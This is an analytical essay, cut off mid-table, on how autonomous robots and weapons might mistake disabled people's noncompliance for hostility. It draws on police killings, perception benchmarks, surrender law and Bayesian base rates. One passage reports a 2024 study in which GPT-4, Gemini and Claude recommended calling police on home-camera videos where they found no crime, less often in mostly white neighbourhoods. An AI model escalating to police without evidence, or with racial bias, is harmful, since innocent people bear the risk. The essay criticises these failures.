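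Four officers ran up to the four-foot-high fence and shouted at Perez, who had fallen and was lying on the ground, to drop the knife. His grandfather told them, "No, no, that's OK, that's OK," and his sister waved her arms and shouted. Perez got to his knees, fell forward onto his hands, stood up and took a step towards the officers with the knife in front of him. They fired 14 bullets and a beanbag from about 12 feet away. According to the Associated Press' *Idaho attorney general says officers who fatally shot intellectually disabled teen won’t*, the officers fired the first shots within 12 seconds of leaving their cars. Perez died a week later.

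The state attorney general's office decided not to charge the officers. Its letter, which Larsen (2025) quotes at length in *Officers in Victor Perez Shooting will not face criminal charges*, is unusually explicit about how the officers inferred intent from noncompliance. Perez's failure to drop the knife and his movement towards them "appeared to the officers to mean Perez intended to do them harm". The office also considered the dispatcher's report that the family did not speak English. It argued that even if Perez had not understood the commands, the officers could infer from his response to uniforms and pointed guns that he "had no intention of cooperating".

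This argument is weak. If Perez did not understand the order, keeping the knife shows very little about whether he meant to cooperate. The step forward is better evidence, since a knife at 12 feet is dangerous. But Perez had an abnormal gait, and a person who struggles to walk may lurch forward when getting up. Even according to the letter, he probably posed no imminent threat because of his disabilities, which the officers did not know about.

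Other officers in the department did know, because they had been to the house before. But the department did not flag addresses for mental health problems, and dispatch had sent the four officers to a location behind a building on a different street. According to CBS News' *Idaho officers won't face charges in fatal shooting of Victor Perez*, the letter adds that "it would have been better for everyone" if they had stayed back from the fence. They approached it to protect the family, which made sense given what they had been told, but this put them within reach of the knife. The city finalised a $4.5 million settlement with the family in November 2026 (Pace, 2026, *Pocatello finalizes $4.5M settlement with Victor Perez’s family*).

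Clare Nowland was 95, had dementia and used a walker, according to Unheard Voices Magazine (2025). On May 17, 2023, staff at her nursing home in Cooma, Australia, called for help because she was carrying a steak knife. Senior Constable Kristian White told her to put it down. Less than three minutes after finding her, he said "bugger it" (also recorded in Aged Care Insite's *Clare Nowland’s family is “struggling” with the decision to keep Kristian White*) and fired his Taser. She fell, hit her head and died a week later of a brain bleed.

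A jury convicted White of manslaughter. The sentencing judge found the force unnecessary, especially against a woman of her age, according to NSW Courts' *Crown Inadequacy Appeal Against Killer Cop Fails*. He gave White a two-year community order with 425 hours of community service. In July 2025, an appeal court refused prosecutors' request to imprison him, according to the Associated Press' *Australian court dismisses bid to imprison ex-police officer who killed 95-year-old* (2025).

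"Bugger it" suggests that White ran out of patience more than it suggests that Nowland had become more dangerous. A timeout can make an autonomous system act in a similar way. When the timeout expires, the system moves on to its next response even if the person has not come closer or become more threatening.

Donald Burgess was 92, had one leg and used a wheelchair. On June 21, 2022, staff at his care home in the south of England reported that he had a knife and was threatening to stab them. He was delirious from a urinary infection, according to *Trigger happy taser cops strike again* (Gould, 2025). When two police officers arrived, he was alone in a room with a cutlery knife.

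PC Stephen Smith immediately told Burgess to put it down or he would be "sprayed or Tasered". Smith then sprayed an irritant in his face and hit his arm with a baton, and PC Rachel Comotto fired her Taser. The officers did all of this within 90 seconds of arriving, according to *Sussex officers sacked for using excessive force on care home resident*, a statement from the IOPC, the English police watchdog. Bhatt Murphy, the family's solicitors, said the whole interaction lasted 80 seconds. Burgess died in hospital three weeks later, though a pathologist found that the officers' actions had not contributed to his death.

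Comotto's barrister argued that she honestly believed she had to act because Burgess might harm himself in his delirium, according to *Colin Banham successfully represents taser officer accused of ABH on elderly resident* (2025), published by the barrister's chambers, No5. The argument has some force, because closing the door would have protected the staff but not Burgess. But it hardly explains the hurry, or how hitting a frail man with a baton would protect him from a table knife. A jury acquitted both officers of assault in May 2025, but a disciplinary panel dismissed them for gross misconduct on October 6, 2026. The watchdog stressed that the incident had not been fast-paced and that nobody else was in immediate danger.

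The staff had already removed most of the danger by leaving Burgess alone in a room. Keeping away from Nowland would have worked too, since anyone able to walk could get away from her. In both homes, the officers treated taking the knife away as urgent when keeping people out of reach would have worked nearly as well.

### How orders increase resistance

Shah (2019), in *A Use of Deadly Force*, finds a recurring pattern in American police shootings of people with mental health conditions. A relative or neighbour calls for help, the police arrive, the person becomes agitated and the police use force. Shah suggests that a person in crisis may not understand commands in a tense encounter, and that officers, who are used to people complying, then take this as defiance.

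An officer's response to noncompliance can cause more of it. The officer shouts an order, and the noise frightens the person, who takes in less of the next order. The officer gets no response, so he shouts louder and comes closer. The person covers his ears or backs away, and when the officer grabs his arm, he pulls free. This looks like resistance, so the officer uses more force, which causes more pain and fear. By the end, the person may really be fighting, and the officer can truthfully report that the person fought.

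Distress can start before anyone gives an order. Terrence Coleman's mother, who had called an ambulance for him in Boston, said he was calm until he saw the police's flashing blue lights. He told the medics he did not want treatment. Police heard a scuffle, went in and shot him, and said he had a knife.

In Pacifica, California, police told Errol Chang, who had schizophrenia, that they only wanted to talk. He refused and barricaded himself inside his home. A SWAT team with assault rifles then ordered him out and threw in flash-bang grenades to scare him. After six hours the team entered, Chang stabbed an officer in the arm, and the team killed him. Nobody can know whether Chang would have hurt anyone if the police had stayed outside. But if he was hiding out of fear, the grenades gave him another reason to stay inside.

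The loop does not always end in a shooting. In June 2026, Burlington, Vermont, agreed to pay $150,000 to settle a lawsuit over the treatment of a 14-year-old with behavioural and intellectual disabilities. The ACLU, which supported the case, says police and paramedics needlessly escalated a routine encounter until they injected the boy with ketamine, a sedative, and forced him out of his bedroom (Vermont Business Magazine, *ACLU*, 2026).

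Even without anger or fear, a machine can get into a loop of giving louder orders that make people less likely to comply. Suppose a robot gives three orders, each louder than the last, and each has a 40% chance of working. About 22% of people will obey none of them. Now suppose the volume distresses some people so much that their chance of complying halves with each order, from 40% to 20% to 10%. About 43% of these people will obey none of the orders. The numbers are invented, but they show that a robot can nearly double noncompliance among people who are no more hostile than anyone else. Its log will show three clear orders and a person growing more agitated. Unless the log also includes the robot's volume and distance, an operator reading it afterwards will be unable to tell that the robot caused the agitation.

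Police can sometimes interrupt the loop by staying back and keeping quiet. The ACLU describes a suicidal man who was pacing outside San Francisco's city hall with a gun. Officers cordoned off the area, brought in negotiators and waited, and he surrendered after several hours. One success does not show that waiting always works, and this one needed enough officers for a cordon. Still, the man's gun made him far more dangerous at a distance than Perez, Nowland or Burgess.

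### When the danger is real

A disabled person can also be dangerous. Gerritt Vos had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and had taken methamphetamine when he ran around a 7-Eleven in Newport Beach, California, on May 29, 2014. He cursed at people and briefly grabbed an employee, yelling "I've got a hostage!" An employee who tried to disarm him got a half-inch cut on the hand. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the police response in *Vos v. City of Newport Beach* (2018).

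At least eight officers gathered outside, took cover behind their cars and got the remaining staff out of the shop. One officer had a launcher for less-lethal projectiles, and two had rifles. Vos pretended to have a gun and shouted at the officers to shoot him. They prepared a loudspeaker, but in about 20 minutes nobody spoke to him. The court pointed out that the officers had given him no commands he could have disobeyed.

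Vos then came out of a back room and ran towards them from about 30 feet away, holding above his head a metal object that turned out to be a display hook. An officer told him twice over the loudspeaker to drop the weapon. The officer with the launcher fired, and within seconds the two with rifles fired as well and killed Vos. About eight seconds had passed since he opened the door.

Vos was charging at the officers, and they thought he was carrying the scissors that had already cut somebody, so they did not have to infer danger from silence or an odd gesture. Schizophrenia may help explain why he charged, but it would not make the scissors less dangerous. Perez also moved towards officers with a blade, but he took one step from behind a fence after getting up off the ground, while Vos ran through an open door. A system could tell the two cases apart by speed, distance and barriers, without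 knowing either man's diagnosis.

The police still had other ways to stop Vos, and the judges disagreed about whether the rifle fire was reasonable. The two riflemen did not know that their colleague had fired the less-lethal round, so they did not wait to see whether it would stop him. The officers also had 20 minutes to try talking to him. That might have failed, since Vos was shouting that he wanted to die. But he was shut in a back room for part of that time, and trying over the loudspeaker would have put nobody at risk.

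### Where the encounters failed

The table below covers people who did not receive a usable order or who could not understand or tolerate one. It cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because these cases became known when they went wrong. It also largely omits officers and bystanders who were hurt because somebody waited too long, so it cannot show how much harm caution causes.

| Failure | Cases | How a machine could repeat it |
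|---|---|---|
| The person could not hear the order or see who gave it | Sanchez, Farmer | It relies on one channel |
| The person had only seconds to respond | Williams, McAlpin, Perez | Its timeout is too short |
| The order was unclear or impossible to obey | Nichols | It has no definition of what counts as obeying |
| The person probably heard the order but did not understand it | al-Hallaq, Nowland, Burgess | It repeats the same words |
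| The order caused panic | al-Hallaq | It counts running away as hostile |
| An attempt to communicate or stand up looked like an attack | Meister, Kelley, possibly Perez | It treats unusual movement as a threat |
| A harmless object looked like a weapon | Farmer, Rios-Soto | It acts on a single uncertain detection |
| Officers did not act on what a relative, carer or neighbour told them | Sanchez, al-Hallaq, Kinsey, Perez | Its triggers ignore what bystanders say |
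| Useful information never reached the officers | Perez | It has no access to what earlier visits revealed |
| One officer's suspicion became another's certainty | al-Hallaq | It passes on a label without the uncertainty |
| Officers moved into danger | Williams, Perez | It moves closer when someone does not comply |
| Officers used more force before the last step could work | Vos | It starts the next response too soon |

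## What a machine observes and what it mistakes for a threat

Many of the police mistakes began with something an officer saw or heard, such as a white stick, a step forward or the lack of an answer. An autonomous system starts from camera frames and sound and reduces them to labels such as "person", "knife" or "hands raised". Everything it does afterwards depends on those labels, so if it labels a white stick as a sword, even a very good rule for dealing with swords will not help the man carrying it.

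Models learn from examples, so they tend to do worst on people missing from those examples. *AJAHR* (Cho, Choi and Choi, 2025), a paper about reconstructing the bodies of amputees from photographs, cites a survey of 704 public datasets of human movement. None of them included disabled people playing sport or doing everyday tasks.

### Speech

A speech recogniser turns sound into the most likely words. Researchers score it by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. A fairly low rate can still be dangerous. If a man says "I can't get up" and the transcript reads "I can get up", the error rate is 25% but the meaning is reversed.

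Cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, strokes and other conditions can cause dysarthria, which is weakened control of the muscles used in speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 systems on 11,218 recordings of people with such conditions. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR, got 13.4% of the words wrong overall, but its errors rose steeply with the severity of the dysarthria, as rated by clinicians.

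| Severity rating | Recordings | Word error rate of the most accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal range) | 2,519 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% |

The last row is based on only ten recordings, so the true figure could be quite different, but the jump between ratings 2 and 3 is based on thousands. The error rate also varied with the cause of the dysarthria, as the same system got 7.3% of words wrong for people with Parkinson's disease and 33.3% for people with cerebral palsy.

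Commercial speech recognition services show the same pattern. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight of them. The leading services got only 1% to 2% of words wrong when the dysarthria was mild, but all eight got more than half wrong when it was severe. The test had just eight speakers, who wore head-mounted microphones, whereas a patrol robot has to pick up a voice from several metres away, over traffic and possibly its own siren. The language may also matter. For one Hungarian speaker with dysarthria, *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) reports error rates of 65% to 76% from four recognisers.

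Moure and colleagues gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis or a detailed clinical profile, which hardly improved the transcripts and often made them worse. In the two models they examined most closely, another speaker's profile worked about as well as the right one. Retraining was much more effective, cutting one model's error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% for speakers who were not in the training data. So a good part of the problem is missing training data, which a manufacturer can fix, although the retrained model still got 18% of words wrong for people with cerebral palsy.

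The software also has to work out who said what. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four video-analysis systems on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras. The systems only had to label the speaker of each utterance as an officer, a member of the public or somebody else, and they got between 28% and 48% wrong. If an officer shouts "I'll shoot you" and the software attributes it to the suspect, the log will wrongly show that the suspect threatened to shoot someone.

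Speech recognition produces an empty transcript for a deaf person who signs, and for someone like Victor Perez, who did not speak. A sign recogniser could fill part of this gap, but it must be trained on the right language, since American and British Sign Language are largely mutually unintelligible. *ASL Citizen* (Desai et al., 2023) reports that a model identified single American signs correctly 63% of the time for people it had not been trained on, and had the right sign among its top ten guesses 91% of the time. Newer models probably do better. But those people were signing one word at a time to a camera, while Jonathan Meister was trying to sign to police officers who were holding his wrists.

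### Body position and movement

To read posture, most systems first draw a box round each person and then estimate where the joints are. A simple rule can classify the posture from those positions. For example, if both wrists are above the shoulders, the software reports raised hands.

A person in a wheelchair is lower than someone standing, their knees stay bent, and the armrests and wheels hide parts of their body. *WheelPose* (2024) reported that existing models for locating people's joints did poorly on wheelchair users because the training data contained too few of them. The best current models do much better. *SAFER-Activities* (Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, without any special training, on 6,846 images of people in wheelchairs. The best scored 91.5 out of 100 for placing joints where human annotators had placed them. The weakest, a small model designed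 for cheap hardware, scored 74.

The gap between these models is wider for wrists, which matter most for detecting raised hands. The best model placed 94.3% of wrists within the permitted distance, and the small one placed 68.2%. If errors in the two wrists were independent, a rule that needs both would get correct positions about 89% of the time with the best model and 47% with the small one. Some of these errors will average out over many frames, but not if an armrest hides the same hand in every frame. The images came from a laboratory with little variety in lighting or viewpoint, so a dark car park would probably lower the scores.

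Cho and colleagues show that models which reconstruct a whole body often add an amputee's missing limb, because they have learned that people have two arms and two legs. In a single photograph, a missing forearm can look just like a forearm held behind the back, which a security system may interpret as a sign of a hidden weapon. Cho and colleagues reduced the problem by generating more than a million artificial images of amputees and training the model to recognise missing limbs. As with retraining on dysarthric speech, the improvement depended on including the affected group in the training data.

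Joint positions also leave out a lot. A common skeleton format ends at the wrists, so it doesn't show whether a hand is open or in a fist, or whether a person is using sign language or waving. More detailed formats include the fingers, but they need a closer or sharper picture.

Movement recognition uses changes in pose over time. A typical model takes a short sequence of poses, 48 frames in the tests by Lamsal and colleagues, and classifies it as one of a fixed list of actions. The system can report only what is on that list. Their list includes "getting up" and "unstable", which describe Perez's last movements rather well. If a security system has only "standing still", "retreating" and "advancing", it will have to classify the same lurch as "advancing".

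Even this dataset, made with frail and disabled people in mind, has few examples of some of these groups. Of about 1,380 labelled stretches of walking, 66 involve a cane or a walking frame, and 14 of those include a tremor. The oldest participant was 58, decades younger than Clare Nowland, who was 95, and Donald Burgess, who was 92.

Training data is also scarce for mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a collection of over 17,000 indoor images covering wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. A second collection adds walking sticks and mobility scooters but has only 5,819 images. Neither has a separate category for long white canes like the one that got Colin Farmer tasered.

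Some security software flags whatever differs from normal instead of looking for specific actions. This is a poor test for danger. If the software is trained on footage of a thousand office workers crossing a lobby, a man with a spastic gait will stand out more than a burglar who walks like an office worker.

### Objects in the hand

An object detector compares part of the image with the categories it has learned and gives each category a score. The designer picks the threshold a score must reach to count as a detection. With a low threshold, the detector finds more real knives but also mislabels more combs, phones and white sticks as knives.

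Disabled people often have something in their hands, such as a cane, a phone for typing messages or a communication board, and they may hold it out towards the person they want to talk to. Human observers have mistaken handheld objects for threats, with grave consequences, as in the cases of Arnaldo Rios-Soto's toy truck and Magdiel Sanchez's pipe, which he also used for gesturing.

Mustafa and Husain tested software that identifies knives from police photographs. It searches a database of 543 types of knife, and British forces already use it. A score of 100 would mean that every picture of the right knife came first in the results. The software scored 86.5 on moderately difficult photographs and 65.3 on hard ones, which had odd angles, extreme lighting or partly hidden blades. An object in a frightened person's hand will usually look more like the hard photographs.

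These scores are still of little use for estimating false alarms, because every photograph in the test showed a knife and the software had to identify which knife it was. Wright needed to know whether Farmer was carrying a blade at all. To measure how well a system can judge that, a tester would have to show it thousands of harmless objects in people's hands, including canes and communication devices, and count how many it classified as weapons.

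### Faces and eyes

Gaze estimation computes the direction of a person's head and eyes. A designer might use it to check whether someone has noticed the robot, which is sensible for most people, or to flag someone who avoids looking at it. But a blind person may face away from the voice they are listening to. Many autistic people avoid eye contact because they find it unpleasant, and some listen better without it. A deaf person who lip-reads stares at the speaker's mouth.

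Emotion recognition infers a feeling from the face. Developers usually train a model on photographs that people have labelled "angry" or "afraid", and it learns to reproduce the labels. It therefore learns how a face looks to other people, which may not match what the person feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a large 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating, so detecting scowls more accurately would not make a scowl a more reliable sign of anger.

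Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, so a terrified person may look blank. Facial paralysis can pull the mouth into what looks like a sneer. Even a correct reading of fear or anger would be weak evidence of a threat, since a person may well feel both when a machine gives him loud commands, and few people respond by attacking it.

### What disability researchers predicted

Díaz Figueroa and co-authors put many such problems in one list in *The risks of autonomous weapons*. Their concern is with weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and they expect such weapons to overlook the following:

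- People who use wheelchairs, sticks, walkers or crutches differ from others in height, speed and ability to react.
- Deaf people cannot obey a spoken warning, and may miss the sounds that tell others to take cover.
- Blind people cannot use visual cues and may need someone to explain that a weapon is there at all. People who are colour-blind may misread its lights.
- People with intellectual disabilities may find orders hard to understand or obey.
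- People with psychosocial disabilities may stay silent, shout or move unexpectedly.
- Face and iris recognition may fail for people with eye deviations or skin conditions, or who cannot hold their head straight.
- Fingerprint readers assume that everyone has fingers and can keep them still.
- Voice recognition may fail for people who need more time or whose words are unclear.

The list also quotes Gerard Quinn, then the UN's special rapporteur on disability, who was concerned that a weapon might mistake an assistive device for a threat.

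This argument is a prediction. As the paper acknowledges, nobody had documented such bias in autonomous weapons when it was written in 2022. Its evidence comes from civilian AI, including a 2018 study of commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from their face. The error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Guessing gender is a very different task from deciding whether someone is about to attack.

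The predictions have held up unevenly since then. The tests of dysarthric speech strongly support the prediction about voice recognition. The wheelchair results are better than one might expect from the list, at least with large models in a well-lit room. About half of the items concern whether a person can receive an order, which a better camera does not change. For example, a deaf woman will not hear a drone's warning even if the drone has located every joint in her body.

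### Reading intent from behaviour

A system can try to judge directly whether a person means harm, instead of detecting a knife or a raised hand. From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried this with human observers, stationing officers at airport checkpoints across the country to watch for behaviour that might reveal stress, fear or deception. A checklist that The Intercept published in 2015 included exaggerated yawning and wide, staring eyes.

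In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that Congress and the TSA limit funding for the TSA's behaviour-detection programme, on which the agency had spent about $900 million. The auditors cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people who try to spot deception from behaviour do about as well as chance, or slightly better. The TSA shortened its list of signs to 36. In 2017 the auditors reviewed the evidence for each sign and found no valid support for 28 of them.

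This weakens the case for automating the existing checklist, though it doesn't rule out software finding a pattern that people miss. A developer who trains a model on officers' judgements will at best get a cheaper and more consistent version of those judgements. Training on outcomes instead would give the model almost nothing to learn from, because attackers at airport checkpoints are so rare. People with a tremor, a fixed stare or a fear of crowds would also trigger many false alarms.

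It is now easy to ask a general-purpose AI model for such a judgement in plain English. In the 2024 paper *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson asked GPT-4, Gemini and Claude about videos from Amazon's Ring home-security cameras. For each video, the models had to say whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. About 39% of the videos showed a crime. The models nearly always answered that there was none or gave an ambiguous response, yet they recommended calling the police for between 20% and 45% of the videos. Some models recommended it less often in mostly white neighbourhoods.

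A model that finds no crime but still recommends calling the police may be reacting to something vague, such as a stranger lingering at a door. The woman waiting for a tow truck in the car park would fit that description. But those three models are long out of date, so their percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

Mustafa and Husain's test is much more recent, but the systems had an easier task. They only had to say what happened in each recording, as a series of events from a list of 16, such as handcuffing, Taser use or a roadside search. An automated judge then checked whether the recording supported each event. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sample events.

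Of the events the best system reported, 13.6% had no adequate support in the recording. For the worst system, the figure was 29.5%. The systems were worse at detecting the right events at roughly the right time. On a measure that penalises both missed and invented events, the best system scored 63.1 out of 100. On recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise, the four systems scored between 37.8 and 49.7. There were only three such recordings, but they are relevant because an autonomous system that deals with noncompliance will often have to interpret shouted orders, sometimes including its own.

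The recordings came from unusually severe incidents, mostly released through the news media, so the systems might do better on a quiet patrol. But the systems had access to whole stretches of video, an advantage over a robot that has to respond as things happen. The test did not separate disabled people from others or cover intent, but a system that invents one event in seven cannot reliably judge what people intend.

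### Recognising surrender

A soldier who surrenders wants the other side to stop treating him as a target at once. A machine that fails to recognize the surrender may kill a person whom the laws of war protect. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who first examined this problem in detail, argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that recognizing surrender is harder than telling soldiers from civilians.

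On this account, a person who surrenders has three intentions: to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, to signal this so that the enemy perceives it, and to make the signal so clear that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third intention is required because surrender works a bit like a promise. Just as saying "I promise" in the right circumstances creates a promise, raising one's hands in the right circumstances turns a lawful target into a protected person. A soldier who has quietly decided to stop shooting has only the first intention, so he has not yet surrendered.

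Gestures of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit, so Sparrow thinks that a machine has to recognise the intention behind them. It also has to deal with soldiers who only pretend to surrender. Feigned surrender is a form of perfidy, and it is a war crime because it makes everyone less willing to accept real surrenders. If a weapon spares everybody who raises their hands, enemy soldiers can do so, wait for it to leave and pick up their rifles again. If it stops accepting the gesture after one false surrender, it may kill the next people who surrender sincerely.

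Sparrow adds that a drone usually can't take prisoners, so soldiers who surrender to it in good faith might be entitled to rejoin the fighting if nobody collects them within a reasonable time. From the air, their return could look the same as perfidy, and an army that often saw this might start to distrust every surrender to a machine.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that a machine does not need to read minds, only to recognise signs of surrender such as raised hands, a white flag or a dropped weapon. International law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the soldier must make that intention clear. Wood argues that machines can recognise these signs reliably.

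Wood has a good point about the first intention. Human soldiers can't read one another's minds either, and nobody expects them to spare an enemy for a private change of heart. Wood's reply is weaker on pretence, and its claim of reliability has little support. It cites articles from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns that can supposedly recognise several signs of surrender, but these are claims about what the guns could do and include no error rates.

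### How far perception has improved

Sparrow wrote that the best computer vision of 2015 could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving system in natural light and varied surroundings. He expected recognising surrender to stay difficult for perhaps several decades.

This is out of date as a general view of machine perception. Machines now routinely locate raised wrists in a clear image, even when the person is sitting in a wheelchair. Sparrow's own example of an easy task shows why that is not enough. He suggested that a machine could identify a human-sized heat source as an enemy soldier if it was within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet still meets that test. To spare him, the machine has to recognise that he had the rifle, then let go of it, and isn't reaching for it now.

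The body-camera systems were bad at following events in shaky, noisy footage. They were also slow, taking between 24 and 39 seconds to process each minute of video. That is fast enough for reviewing a recording after a shift, but may be too slow for responding to a man with his hands up. Smaller models that only track joints run much faster but capture much less of what is going on. So Sparrow's pessimism now applies mainly to bad conditions and context, and much less to the gesture itself. It will probably become still less justified as video models improve.

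Sparrow considers three standards for how well a machine must recognize surrender. It could have to do as well as soldiers actually do in the field. It could have to do as well as soldiers would if they made every reasonable effort, which is more demanding because real soldiers are sometimes careless. Or it could have to come close to never attacking anyone who has surrendered.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended the first standard, arguing that nobody is worse off if a robot recognises surrender as often as the soldiers it replaces, and that once it does better, refusing to use it leads to avoidable deaths. This is a serious argument, but applying it requires a figure for how often soldiers miss a surrender, and the people best placed to report a miss have often been killed. Soldiers also miss surrenders partly because they are frightened, exhausted or angry, and an expendable machine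 can be held to at least the second standard without much hardship.

An average can also hide which people the errors affect. Suppose that 98 of every 100 surrendering soldiers can raise both arms, and that a machine recognises all 98 but neither of the other two. Suppose also that a human soldier recognises 95% of surrenders, whether or not the person can raise both arms. A test that reports only the average would rank the machine higher, yet a man with a shattered arm would have a 95% chance of being recognised by the soldier and no chance with the machine.

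Sparrow also examines four ways to manage with machines that recognise surrender poorly:

1. **Ask a human first.** The machine needs permission before each attack. This gives up much of the military advantage, since it fails when communications are jammed or when the fighting is too fast for a person to decide well.
2. **Limit the targets or the weapons.** The machine attacks only other machines, people who are firing at that moment, or equipment. Alternatively, it carries only "non-lethal" weapons. But shooting at a tank's gun can kill the crew, and a rubber bullet can kill a person it hits in the temple.
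3. **Issue surrender beacons.** Soldiers carry a transmitter that sends an agreed signal. Ships and aircraft could have one, but militias probably wouldn't.
4. **Restrict the machines to places where surrender is easy to recognise.** A tank crew reverses the turret, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces. Sparrow finds this the most promising of the four, but it rules out fighting infantry in towns or jungle.

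The first has turned out to be more practical than Sparrow expected, at least for capturing people. The Russians who surrendered to Ukrainian machines were surrendering to remote pilots, who could watch what they did next. The fourth does little for anyone on foot, and nearly every disabled person in the police cases was on foot or in a chair.

### Surrender without raised hands

Raised hands work as a signal because most people can raise their hands and it is hard to shoot while doing so. Someone with a paralysed or missing arm can't give the full signal, and a model that fills in missing limbs may label one hand as hidden. Someone with severe arthritis may be able to raise his hands only to his chest, where they look ready to grab something. A man who depends on crutches would fall over if he raised both hands, and the fall may look like a dive for cover.

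Explosions often deafen soldiers in battle, so a soldier may not hear a drone demand his surrender. If he sees the drone, he may stay still to show that he is harmless, and the software could count his stillness as refusal.

Wood notes that a soldier can surrender with a white flag or in words as well as by raising his hands, and that the law separately protects anyone too wounded or sick to defend himself. A man who can't lift his arms may therefore be protected without signalling. But how much an attacker must notice depends on what he could reasonably know, and Wood accepts that a pilot will recognise fewer of the wounded men in a trench than an infantryman there would. The same allowance would seem to apply to a machine with poor sensors. That gives armies an uncomfortable incentive to use poor sensors, unless they also have to keep such machines away from places where wounded people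 are likely to be.

A better recogniser would accept many signs that an attack is less likely, such as an empty hand held out to the side, a rifle pushed away, a person lying flat or a companion waving a shirt. None of these requires two working arms. Accepting more signs also gives people more ways to deceive the machine, but the machine can take some of that risk if it keeps its distance and keeps watching the rifle.

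Sparrow treats surrender beacons as a partial fix at best, but they would help some of these people a great deal, because a person who can't hear or can move only one finger could still switch one on. But if armies made the beacon the only valid way to surrender to a machine, as Sparrow warns they might have to, a soldier who had lost his could remain a target even while standing in the open with both hands up.

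Civilians have a different problem, because they aren't fighting and so can't surrender. If an old man with dementia wanders up to a sentry gun and it demands his surrender, he has no rifle to drop and may not understand what the voice is telling him to do. He could fail every test for surrender even though the machine had no right to threaten him.

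## What noncompliance says about intent

Even if a robot's cameras and microphones work perfectly and it correctly records that a man has ignored three orders to leave, it can't determine why from that record alone. To estimate how likely he is to be dangerous, it also needs data on how common dangerous people are in that place and how often people who are not dangerous ignore orders, which no camera provides.

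### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a patrol robot gives a spoken order to 10,000 people over several months. 100 of them (1%) are hostile. Another 400 (4%) cannot hear or understand it, perhaps because they are deaf, asleep or don't speak the language. The other 9,500 (95%) are able and willing to comply. These percentages are *base rates*, meaning the chance that a person belongs to each group before the robot knows anything about that person.

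Hostile people fail to comply with a single order 90% of the time. People who can't receive the order fail 95% of the time rather than 100%, because a few happen to walk away anyway. People who are able and willing to comply fail 5% of the time, for instance because a passing lorry drowned out the order.

After one order, then, 90 hostile people are still there, along with 380 who could not receive it and 475 who were able and willing but missed it. That makes 945 people, of whom 90 are hostile, or 9.5%. This calculation is Bayes' rule, which is usually written with a vertical bar that means "given":

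P(hostile | failed) = P(failed | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ P(failed) = 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0945 = 0.095

The 90% and the 9.5% are easy to confuse. Few people who fail to comply are hostile (the 9.5%), even though hostile people nearly always fail to comply (the 90%), because harmless people far outnumber hostile ones.

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Failing to comply is 18 times as probable for a hostile person as for an able and willing one (0.90 ÷ 0.05). But when hostility is compared with being unable to receive the order, the ratio is 0.95, so the failure is very slight evidence against hostility. A designer who calculates only the first ratio will build a robot that is far too suspicious of deaf people.

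### Why repeating the order adds so little

In the example, 417 people do not comply with any of the three warnings. About 73 of them are hostile, 343 cannot receive spoken orders, and one is able and willing to comply but missed all three by chance. A person in this group therefore has a 17.5% chance of being hostile and an 82% chance of being unable to receive the orders. Most escalation ladders nonetheless repeat the order, on the assumption that someone who does not comply with three warnings is refusing deliberately.

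Suppose the designer sorts people only into "hostile" and "harmless". Of the 9,900 harmless people, 855 fail to comply with the first order, so the designer gives the harmless group a failure rate of 8.6%. This average is correct, and so is the model's 9.5% probability of hostility after one failure. The error begins with the second order, because the model treats each failure as independent. It cubes 8.6% and estimates that only about six harmless people would fail to comply with all three orders, when the real number is 344. The model therefore puts the probability of hostility after three failures at 92%.

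| Orders ignored | Hostile | Cannot receive the order | Able and willing | Hostile, according to the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 40.2% | 50.3% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 77.5% | 5.1% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 82.2% | 0.3% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 87.3% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Repeated failures to comply are not independent, because the cause of the first usually remains. A deaf man who missed the first order will probably miss another ten seconds later. In this example, the first failure multiplies the odds of hostility by 10.4, the second by 2.0 and the third by only 1.006. Each later failure slightly lowers the odds, because deaf people fail to comply slightly more often than attackers do.

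Repeating an order gives another chance to people who missed it but are able to comply, and nearly all of them do. But repetition can't distinguish deaf people from hostile ones. Giving the order through another channel might, because whatever caused the earlier failures may not affect that channel.

This error is hard to catch in testing because the model will look perfectly calibrated if the designer checks it against what people do after a single order.

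The example also leaves out people who refuse without meaning any harm, like the woman in the car park who doesn't take orders from robots. If 3% of people are like her and ignore orders as often as attackers do, the probability of hostility after three failures falls from 17.5% to 11.5%. Some attackers will also comply in order to get closer, so the most dangerous people may be among those who obey. If hostile people ignore each order only half the time, the probability of hostility after three failures in the original example falls to 3.5%.

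### When hostility becomes likely

Different base rates give very different answers. The table keeps the same failure rates and changes only who is there.

| Hostile | Cannot receive the order | Probability of hostility after one failure | After three | After three, according to the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 53% |
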